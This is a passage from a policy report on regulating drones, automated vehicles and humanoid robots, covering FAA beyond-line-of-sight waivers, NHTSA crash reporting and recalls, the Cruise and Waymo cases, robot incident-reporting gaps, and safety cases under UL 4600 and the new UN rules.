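Writing a rule for flying drones beyond the pilot's sight has been much harder. A delivery company cannot make money if somebody has to keep every drone in view, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that a disaster area may stretch for dozens of miles. The danger is that a drone will hit a helicopter or small plane that nobody saw, so an operator seeking a waiver has to explain how it will detect and avoid other aircraft.

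*FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) gives figures for 2024 from an audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) gives the count for December 2025.

| Kind of permission | Number granted |
|---|---|
| Waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight, to October 2024 | 190, held by 134 operators |
| The same, to December 2025 | More than 1,000 |
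| Air carrier certificates for drone delivery | 6 |
| Exemptions for agricultural drones, to April 2024 | Covered 38 models |

The audit also counted 26,870 "approvals" for flights beyond visual line of sight in 2023, up from 1,229 in 2020. That figure must include far more than waivers, so it is a poor measure of how many operators had permission.

The process became faster with practice. An air carrier certificate at first took two and a half years on average, and later took six to eight months. The FAA aims to decide on a waiver within 90 days. But more than half of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed said the FAA had not made its requirements clear. Some had waited a long time or received conflicting answers from different FAA offices. A company that has to guess what the regulator wants will tend to copy the last successful application, so the regulator learns very little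 from it.

### What the pilot programmes taught the FAA

The FAA also ran programmes to learn from flights. The Integration Pilot Program lasted from 2017 to 2020, and its successor, BEYOND, worked through eight state, local and tribal bodies. By the end of its first phase, BEYOND had logged 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond visual line of sight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

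Most of those flights used a visual observer, a person on the ground who watched for other aircraft. When the Inspector General examined BEYOND, fewer than 763 of its more than 44,000 flights beyond visual line of sight had taken place without one. Two other FAA partnerships had recorded about 80,000 such flights, all with observers. Across all three, roughly 0.6% of flights had no observer. A rule for routine drone delivery has to cover the harder case of flights without observers, and flights with observers provide little evidence about it.

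The flights were also unrepresentative, because two of BEYOND's eight lead participants accounted for 95% of those beyond visual line of sight. The records were unreliable too. The FAA listed one operator's flights as having an observer when the operator said they had none, so the 0.6% figure may be wrong.

FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration* describes reporting duties attached to waivers and exemptions so that the data could inform policy. The agency was weaker at using the data than at requesting it. In 2023 GAO reported that the FAA had no formal process for drawing lessons from its waivers and pilot programmes, and according to an update to GAO's *Drones*, it was still developing one in January 2024. In 2025 the Inspector General found that the FAA "is not using comprehensive data to inform rulemaking" and did not combine flight data from its various offices.

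The U.S. Department of Transportation maintains that BEYOND produced critical safety data that informed the coming rule. Both accounts could be true, since officials who spend years reviewing applications learn a lot that is never recorded in a database. But outsiders can't check that knowledge, and it is lost when the officials leave. The Inspector General found that turnover among programme managers had affected all but one of the lead participants.

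The FAA accepted all seven of the Inspector General's recommendations, including a single searchable store of flight data, and planned to carry them out by May 2026. In August 2026 it announced that it would choose eight new participants for BEYOND's second phase. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) says this phase will also cover airports and cross-border flights.

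### The proposed rule for flights beyond visual line of sight

In March 2022, an advisory committee gave the FAA its recommendations for a general rule. Robbins, speaking for the drone industry, complained to Congress 39 months later that there was still no draft. The FAA published one on 7 August 2025, nearly eleven months after Congress's deadline. The proposed rule would cover drones up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Instead of seeking a waiver, an operator would apply for a standard permit or a longer-lasting certificate with stricter reporting duties.

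The final rule is also late. President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish it by 1 February 2026, and Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that on 8 December the rule was still under White House review, which began on 10 July.

The main dispute is over which aircraft must yield. Drones currently have to yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, the pilots' association, wants drones to be able to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to this dispute rather than to bureaucratic drift. The dispute may explain much of the delay in 2026, when the FAA reopened public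 comments on the question, but it doesn't explain why the draft took more than three years.

The dispute also reflects the FAA's limited experience with the aircraft at issue, which are gliders, crop dusters and others that may not broadcast their position. Most of the waivers relied on receiving such broadcasts, so the FAA gained much more experience with aircraft that transmit them.

For flights beyond the pilot's sight, waivers have mostly served in place of a rule. That was better than a ban, since useful flights could begin years earlier and in small numbers. But twelve years after the first exemptions, an operator still needs individual permission for such flights. Waivers have also given some companies a reason to be wary of the proposed rule. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports fears that it would take away freedoms operators already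 have under waivers. Any scheme of individual permissions may have this problem, because the companies with the most experience to share may also benefit from the exceptions.

### California's three permits

California avoided some of these difficulties by setting out the stages for automated vehicles in advance. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits:

| Permit | Available since | Main conditions |
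|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | September 2014 | A trained driver ready to take over, $5 million of insurance or equivalent, and reports on crashes and disengagements |
| Testing without a driver | April 2018 | A communication link to the vehicle and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
| Deployment to the public | April 2018 | A data recorder and evidence from testing that the vehicle is safe for public roads |

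A separate state commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Dozens of companies have held the first DMV permit, but only a handful have reached the third. Waymo received a driverless testing permit in October 2018 and a deployment permit almost three years later. The state can also withdraw permission, and it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023. The FAA's waivers had no comparable sequence from which an operator could know the next step.

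The data was again the weak point. A disengagement occurs when the software gives up control or the test driver takes it back. Companies had to report disengagements every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles driven between disengagements. But each company had some discretion over which disengagements to count, and a car on quiet suburban streets will score better than an equally good car in central San Francisco. A test driver who worries about the ranking might also wait too long before taking over.

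In April 2025 the DMV proposed a revision that would replace these reports with data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The DMV had evidently decided, after a decade, that the reports measured the wrong thing. The revision would also open the scheme to heavy trucks and require at least 50,000 miles of driving at each stage of testing for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. These distances are modest, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. Testing over 50,000 miles can expose a clumsy system but gives almost no evidence of whether it will kill fewer people than human drivers do.

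### AV STEP and the lack of a federal gate

The federal government has less control than California over the deployment of automated vehicles. A company may put an automated vehicle on American roads without NHTSA's approval if state law allows it and the vehicle meets the ordinary safety standards, which contain no rules specific to automated driving. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) therefore proposed a voluntary scheme, AV STEP.

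Step 1 was for vehicles with trained staff ready to intervene, and Step 2 was for vehicles without such staff. An applicant would describe where and how its vehicles would operate, how they would obey traffic law and what they would do after a failure. It would also pay for an independent assessment of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Once admitted, the applicant would report regularly and after certain events, and NHTSA would publish much of what it received.

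The benefit of joining AV STEP depended on a company's vehicle. A vehicle without a steering wheel or mirrors needs an exemption from the ordinary standards, and AV STEP offered a route designed for that. A company whose vehicles already complied would get a chance to show its commitment to safety, but admission would not count as an assurance that the vehicle was safe. A compliant company with poor results would probably have had little reason to apply, and the voluntary self-assessments had already shown that public credit does little to motivate some companies.

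NHTSA explained that the data, methods and metrics needed for a standard on automated driving "do not yet exist", and it hoped that AV STEP would help to supply them. This plan to gather evidence meets half of the test for planned adaptation, but NHTSA said only that it might eventually need a standard and did not commit to a date for considering one.

The AV STEP proposal appeared in the Federal Register in January 2025, days before a change of administration. The new administration announced its own framework that April and widened an existing exemption programme to include American-built vehicles. NHTSA does not appear to have finalised the proposal. Companies could therefore seek exemptions without joining the AV STEP reporting scheme, which removed the strongest reason to volunteer.

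### Zones and sandboxes for robots

Regulators have the same problem with robots that NHTSA has with compliant vehicles, usually without a permit system like California's to make up for it. They can ask for data in exchange for permission to fly an aircraft or test a car on the road, but most robots need no permission. A shop in Texas can buy a humanoid and switch it on, and under the EU's Machinery Regulation most makers of walking robots will be able to assess their own products. A supervised trial would give such companies more paperwork without letting them do anything they can't do already.

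The exceptions are mostly robots that enter spaces that already require permission. Japan created a special zone in Fukuoka in 2003, where researchers from Waseda University tested walking robots on public streets. Later, companies needed individual permits to test delivery robots on Japanese roads. Since April 2023 they have been able to run small ones on pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour after notifying the local authorities. South Korea likewise began by exempting individual delivery robots, under a regulatory sandbox that suspends or relaxes particular rules for a supervised trial. Since November 2023 any outdoor robot that passes a safety certification has been able to use the pavement.

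These are the best examples of a completed loop for robots, which took about four years in South Korea. Neither country's pavement rules cover a humanoid in a shop, but workplace rules can sometimes provide the necessary gate. From 2020, South Korea used a zone in Daegu to test robot arms that work while their base is moving. Its safety rules had made such work impractical without fences.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave each member state until August 2026 to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. A company agrees a plan with the authority running the sandbox and receives a report at the end. If it follows the plan in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone its system injures. The authorities also report each year on what they have learned.

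Sandboxes offer robot makers little so far. Under the 2026 amendment, they apply to machinery only once the Commission has written the new AI requirements into the machinery rules. Until then, robot makers have few duties under the Act that a sandbox could protect them from. Help with interpreting the Machinery Regulation might attract them more, since makers of walking robots would probably like to know what an inspector will accept.

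China has the largest programme. In June 2026 MIIT and the state-assets regulator launched an initiative to put humanoids into regular use in representative settings by the end of the year, and to build the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand. Xinhua describes targets for validation and deployment but no duty to report falls, injuries or remote operation to a safety regulator. Validation here may mean checking whether a robot can do the job. MIIT also promotes the industry, so the programme lacks the separation between gathering evidence and making decisions that McCray and colleagues found in all five of their cases.

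The missing reporting requirement would not be hard to add. The state can set conditions for companies it owns even where the law does not require a permit, and makers already log much of what their robots do. If participants had to report operating hours, falls and time under remote control to a body outside MIIT, China would soon know more than any other country about how humanoids behave in ordinary use. It could have that evidence before the compulsory standard on mechanical safety is final.

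## Mandatory incident reporting and recalls

A government can make companies report accidents even if it has never set a safety standard for their product. American road-safety law doesn't limit how often a driverless car may hit a cyclist, but a manufacturer must recall any vehicle with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. A reporting duty helps the regulator find those defects. The duty must specify which kinds of accident count, which company has to report them and by when, and it must provide for some publication of the results. To act on the reports, the regulator also needs the power to investigate and to force a recall.

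Mandatory incident reporting and recalls suit a new technology because the regulator can start before it knows what a good standard would contain. The disadvantage is that the evidence consists of accidents that have already happened.

### The Standing General Order

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, ordered 108 companies (FreightWaves, *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*) to report crashes involving automated driving. It needed no new statute because existing law lets it demand reports from anyone. Manufacturers already filed some injury reports, but according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), these were of little use because they arrived every three months, depended on somebody alleging a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automation.

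The Standing General Order covers driver-assistance systems at SAE Level 2, where the driver must keep watching the road, and automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5. These are the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
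| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company isn't exempt from reporting if its software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears through a news story or lawsuit and hasn't confirmed the facts. Penalties run up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

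NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, only changed the filing system, and the second took effect in May 2023. The third, in force since June 2025, made the largest cuts. It relaxed the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, which had required companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. It also ended duplicate reports of the same crash and monthly reports from companies with nothing to disclose.

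Those cuts probably did little harm. It is harder to defend ending the reporting requirement for Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed but nobody went to hospital, because millions of privately owned cars have Level 2 systems. Consumer Reports argued that the government should have strengthened the programme instead.

NHTSA's current reporting order expires in April 2028. In May 2026 the agency left it unchanged and said it planned a rulemaking to turn it into a permanent regulation. The order named 106 companies at that time, whereas only 27 had published voluntary safety self-assessments by late 2024. It is a fair example of adaptive regulation, since it has an expiry date and NHTSA has revised it based on experience. But it sets no requirements for engineers to build to or test against, so it doesn't make up for the lack of a safety standard.

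### What the crash reports can show

NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered a little over ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems, of which Tesla reported 273 and Honda 90. They had also reported 130 crashes with automated driving systems, of which Waymo reported 62. NHTSA now expects an average of 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year, which it says matches what it has been receiving, and 5,425 for automated driving.

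Tesla's 70% share of the early Level 2 reports does not mean its cars were the most dangerous. Many Teslas send data to the company after a crash, while another manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data recording may report more crashes for that reason alone.

The missing mileage is an even bigger problem. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 10 over 1 million. The second has more than eight times the crash rate, but the order doesn't require either company to disclose its mileage, so the first looks worse. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate, but they can't do the same for competitors that keep their mileage private. NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system, not a scorecard, and that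 it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves a city with no good way to compare two robotaxi companies.

Some crashes also appear more than once, when companies file updates or hold different information about the same event. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has withheld many of its written accounts. Without the account, a reader may not be able to tell whether the car drove into a cyclist or a cyclist rode into a stationary car.

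NHTSA compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. It does not have an outside party verify them, arguing that this would delay the reports. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla for reporting crashes months late. Tesla blamed the delay on a problem with its data collection.

The reports have still led to action. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or dust with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Without a central collection of reports, NHTSA could easily have missed four crashes in such a large fleet.

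### The Cruise crash

The order's hardest test so far began in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise, it did so because it had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

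According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise staff summarised the crash for NHTSA on a video call the morning after it happened, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day, then filed its compulsory report, which also omitted the dragging. The follow-up report on 11 October left it out too, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

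California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Luu's summary, the DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and had not disclosed the second movement. The state commission that licenses passenger services also suspended Cruise's permit. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and, about a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Its chief executive resigned.

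A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no proof that staff had set out to deceive regulators, but it harshly criticized the company. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) quotes the firm's finding of "a fundamental misapprehension" in how Cruise dealt with regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation.

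| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California's utilities commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never got its driverless service back to normal, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The reporting duty exposed Cruise to punishment for lying, but the harshest penalty depended on California's permit system, and most robots need no permit that a regulator could suspend.

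NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage by postcode, software updates and known traffic violations. The agency evidently finds this information useful, but requested it only after Cruise had misled the agency.

### Waymo's recall over school buses

A software recall can be much faster than one in which owners take their cars to a garage. In 2025 Waymo's cars began passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Most of the dates come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

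| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a software release that changes how its cars predict what other road users will do |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of a car slowing for a school bus and then passing it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles |
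| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the August release, that feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. An improvement to one part of the software had made an older part dangerous, a kind of fault that is difficult to catch by testing each part separately.

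The fix took 12 days to reach the fleet. The rollout finished eight weeks after the first known case and more than three weeks before the formal recall. The fault had also reached the fleet through a software update. A company can spread a fault this way as quickly as a fix, so it matters a great deal whether it sends each release to a few vehicles first and monitors them.

The fix does not seem to have fully solved the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, most of the incidents known to NHTSA had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That comparison makes the fix look somewhat worse than it was,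 because it covers almost a year after the fix and less than two months before it, but a successful fix should have left very few incidents.

At least one later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. A remote assistant, asked whether the bus had its signals on, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Updating the driving software would not have corrected the assistant's mistake, and robot makers that rely on remote operators could have the same problem.

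None of these cases involved a collision, so the Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report them. Much of the evidence came from the school district, whose buses carry cameras. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses to the order because of the extra burden. It could have required reports of a few defined kinds, such as passing a stopped school bus, without requiring a report of every hard brake.

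Waymo has also issued recalls without having an immediate fix. After its cars drove into standing water, it restricted where and in what weather they could operate. All affected vehicles had the new limits by 20 April 2026, while a permanent remedy was still in development (NHTSA, 2026). In November the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways because three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Restricting where a machine operates is often quicker than improving its performance, and this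 would also apply to a humanoid robot that has trouble with stairs.

In December 2023, in one of its largest recalls, Tesla updated about two million cars to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot. Four months later NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing. Someone therefore needs to check whether a recall worked, as NHTSA did in both cases.

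### Who has to report a robot injury

No regulator has issued an equivalent of the Standing General Order for robots. Several general duties might apply instead, each with its own trigger.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace-safety rules | The employer | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
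| US consumer-product law | The maker, importer, distributor or retailer | Information suggesting a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | The maker | An accident in which a consumer product kills or seriously harms someone | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider of the AI system | Death or serious harm, among other things | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
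| California and New York frontier-AI laws | The developer of a very large AI model | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |

The duties in the last two rows will rarely apply to robot incidents at the end of 2026. The AI Act's duty for high-risk systems will probably not apply to robots until 2028. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the Commission, but many robots run on smaller models. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. California's covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and is mainly about catastrophes. It also covers injuries that result when a developer loses control of such a model, but a robot misjudging the distance to a person's arm would probably not count as loss of control.

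If a humanoid robot in an Ohio warehouse hits a worker and breaks her arm, and the hospital admits her, her employer must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours. If the hospital sets the arm and sends her home, the employer only has to record the injury in its log, which larger warehouses submit once a year. The robot's maker doesn't have to tell OSHA in either case, even though it may be the only company that knows whether the same model has hit workers at other customers' sites.

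Suppose a home robot crushes a child's finger. The parents can file a complaint on SaferProducts.gov, a public site run by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), but they don't have to. The maker must report if it has information suggesting a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk, but it might argue that the robot worked as designed and the child reached into the wrong place. Reports can also come late. By the time Peloton, which makes exercise machines, reported a hazard with one of its treadmills, it knew of more than 150 incidents in which people, pets or objects had been pulled underneath, including the death of a child. It later paid a penalty of about $19 million. In the EU the maker's duty would be clearer, because a serious accident itself triggers the duty to report.

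If a dancing robot knocks over a visitor in an American shopping centre, these rules may not cover the incident. The visitor is not an employee, and a robot rented from an events company may not count as a consumer product. This is a large gap because entertainment is one of the main uses of humanoids. China, where most humanoids work, requires producers to tell provincial regulators within two working days if a consumer product has caused or may cause death or serious injury. That rule may not cover robots sold to businesses either.

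### What the public record shows about robots

No public database would reliably show that a foundation model was involved in any of these accidents. OSHA's published severe-injury reports include a short description by the employer that might mention a robot, but they have no field for its software. The federal database also leaves out most workplaces in California and other states that run their own programmes. SaferProducts.gov records the product's brand and model. Companies' hazard reports to the CPSC usually stay confidential unless there is a recall. California will publish only anonymised summaries. NHTSA's form, by contrast, has fields for whether automation was on and which version it was.

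Researchers have had to search the descriptions for words such as "robot". Larry Layne used this method to find 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022, most of them involving stationary robots. Almost all of these machines predate foundation models. A similar search could find future accidents with humanoids, but it could not show whether the robot was running a learned model, playing back a routine or being controlled by a remote operator.

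The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) is an entry in a private register of incidents with commercial robots. The register is useful, but this entry, on the school-bus query, rests on three press reports. A register that relies on press coverage is far more likely to include an incident with a robotaxi on a public street than one with a humanoid in a warehouse.

The press has reported several robot incidents in some detail:

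- In 2021 an industrial robot at Tesla's Texas factory pinned an engineer and left him with an open wound.
- In November 2023 a robot in a South Korean vegetable-packing plant crushed a man to death, apparently after failing to distinguish him from a box.
- In February 2025 a Unitree humanoid lurched towards spectators at a festival in China before staff pulled it back.

The first two were conventional machines, and there is no good evidence that a foundation model was controlling the third. This is only weak reassurance about foundation models, because the databases would reveal so little.

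The most detailed public claims about a humanoid maker come from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, filed against the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he made his most detailed safety complaints. He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that impact tests had measured forces about 20 times the pain threshold. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door, that the company had no formal system for reporting incidents when he arrived, and that it weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure responded that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

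These are allegations by a former employee who is suing over his dismissal and has reason to put them strongly. But even if the refrigerator incident happened as he describes, none of the duties in the table would clearly have required Figure to report it, because nobody was hurt and the robot was not on sale as a consumer product. The public learned of it only through his lawsuit.

The United States could require incident reports for home robots without a new statute. The CPSC can already order companies to file reports for a specific regulatory or enforcement purpose, a power similar to the one NHTSA used in 2021. It could order makers of home robots to report every injury, the model version running at the time, whether a remote operator was in control, and the total hours of operation. OSHA would have more difficulty doing the same for workplace robots, because its reporting rules apply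 to employers, not to the companies that make their machines.

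## Safety cases and audited safety management

A safety case is a maker's structured argument, presented before a robot starts work, for why the robot should be safe, in a form that somebody else can check. Incident reports, by contrast, reach a regulator after a robot has hurt someone. NHTSA's AV STEP proposal would have had outsiders assess this kind of argument. Safety cases suit machines that no detailed standard covers, because the maker can choose its own methods but has to justify them.

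Safety cases are older than self-driving cars. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum made them central to the first worldwide rules for automated driving.

### A safety case for a robot that moves boxes

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that something is safe in a particular respect. The evidence might be test results, calculations or operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is often missing from ordinary paperwork. For example, a folder of reports may show that a robot passed 400 tests but include no explanation of why those were the right tests to run.

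Suppose a maker wants to put a humanoid 1.7 metres tall in a warehouse, where it will carry boxes of up to 15 kilograms past trained workers. The main claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for that job in that area. The maker could divide it into four smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will not strike a worker hard enough to injure them | A limiter separate from the AI model caps the arms' speed and force | Force-gauge readings and a reliability calculation for the limiter |
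| It will not fall on a worker | It puts down its box and kneels before anyone comes within reach of a fall | Trials with shoves, wet floors and failing batteries, plus the time it takes to kneel |
| It will not drop a box on a worker | It carries boxes below waist height and stops when someone is close | Records of dropped boxes and tests with damaged packaging |
| These claims will stay true | The maker repeats the relevant tests before each software update and investigates every fall | Test logs, incident records and the name of the person who can stop a release |

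The argument for the second claim can expose a weakness. If the robot falls while holding a box, it might hit someone 2.5 metres away. It needs two seconds to put the box down and kneel, and a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. The robot must therefore detect the worker at least 5.7 metres away, even if it stops walking immediately. If shelves block its view beyond 4 metres, the claim fails, however well the robot did in the trials. The maker could move the shelves, fence off the aisle or find a way for the robot to put the box down and kneel in about 0.9 seconds.

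The safety case is valid only for this warehouse. For a toy shop, the maker would need new evidence for nearly every row, because children are smaller, more fragile and less predictable than trained workers.

### What an auditor examines

A safety management system is the set of routines a company uses to find and deal with hazards. If a night-shift worker sees the robot stumble, the system should ensure that she knows where to report it, that an engineer investigates, and that somebody has the authority to stop the other robots. It should also require engineers to revise the safety case if the stumble proves part of it wrong.

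An auditor of this system mostly examines records and interviews staff. She might pick a stumble from a robot's logs, then check whether anyone reported it, how long the investigation took and whether the fix reached every robot. Starting with the logs is better than starting with the company's list of incidents, which leaves out anything staff failed to report. She would also ask how the company checks its suppliers and whether the person who approves software releases can refuse one the sales department wants.

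Robert Gruendel's lawsuit alleges that Figure AI once had no formal system for reporting incidents. If so, an auditor should have noticed within a day. But good routines don't guarantee a safe product, and outside certification under Responsible Care had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. An audit is therefore more useful when somebody also examines the safety case and tests the machine.

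### From UL 4600 to the United Nations

In April 2020, the American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. A company following it writes a safety case, considers the standard's long lists of hazards and mistakes, and gets an independent assessment. The standard sets no thresholds to meet, such as a maximum crash rate or braking distance. Engineers had this guidance unusually early, six months before Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix.

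Companies have used UL 4600, but no complete public list of them exists, so how widely it is used is unknown. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with the newer ISO 5083 to cover a vehicle's whole life, including monitoring after deployment.

The UN rules apply to vehicles at SAE Level 3 and above. They have five main requirements:

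- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs an audited system covering development, production and use on the road.
- **Credible simulation.** It must show that its virtual tests are realistic enough to rely on. A June amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also make it document the limits of each set of simulation tools.
- **Physical tests.** It must test the vehicle on tracks and on real roads.
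- **A safety case.** It must argue from this evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".
- **Reporting after sale.** Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, describe prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and annual safety data.

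The vehicle must also record safety data. The framework assumes that the vehicle's software will not keep learning while it drives, although the manufacturer can still update the software.

How long the automated driving rules took depends on when one starts counting. Canada's delegate traced the work back a decade, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The group that developed the text started in 2019, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports two years of intensive drafting.

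| Date | Step for the UN rules |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The working group begins |
| January 2026 | A UN working party approves the drafts |
| 24 June 2026 | Countries adopt the rules in two separate votes |
| 30 July 2026 | The UN formally notifies countries of the binding version |
| About 30 January 2027 | The binding version takes effect, unless too many countries object |
| March 2027 | Possible adoption of official guidance on interpreting the rules |

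If this schedule holds, authorities could start judging safety cases about two months before they have the final guidance on how to do it.

Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had reached 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2025, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The binding rules will arrive more than six years after Waymo's public launch. In The Star's *UN* (2024), UN official François Guichard said that settling the rules first was in line with earlier advances in motoring, which was fair if he meant settling them before mass production.

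It is hard to tell how much UL 4600 contributed, but it probably did more to make regulators and companies comfortable with safety cases than to shape the UN text. It gave companies several years of practice, and NHTSA discussed it in 2020 when asking for ideas about regulating automated driving. But safety cases were already common in other industries, and the UN group started work before UL published its standard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) had also required manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems posed no unreasonable risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complains that the UN's structure differs from how companies have organised their existing safety work.

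### How far the rules bind the United States

The forum adopted nearly identical rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. A government authority must approve a vehicle before sale, and other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. The regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the members object (United Nations, 2026). Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members, which seems unlikely because the vote was unanimous. Individual countries can still opt out.

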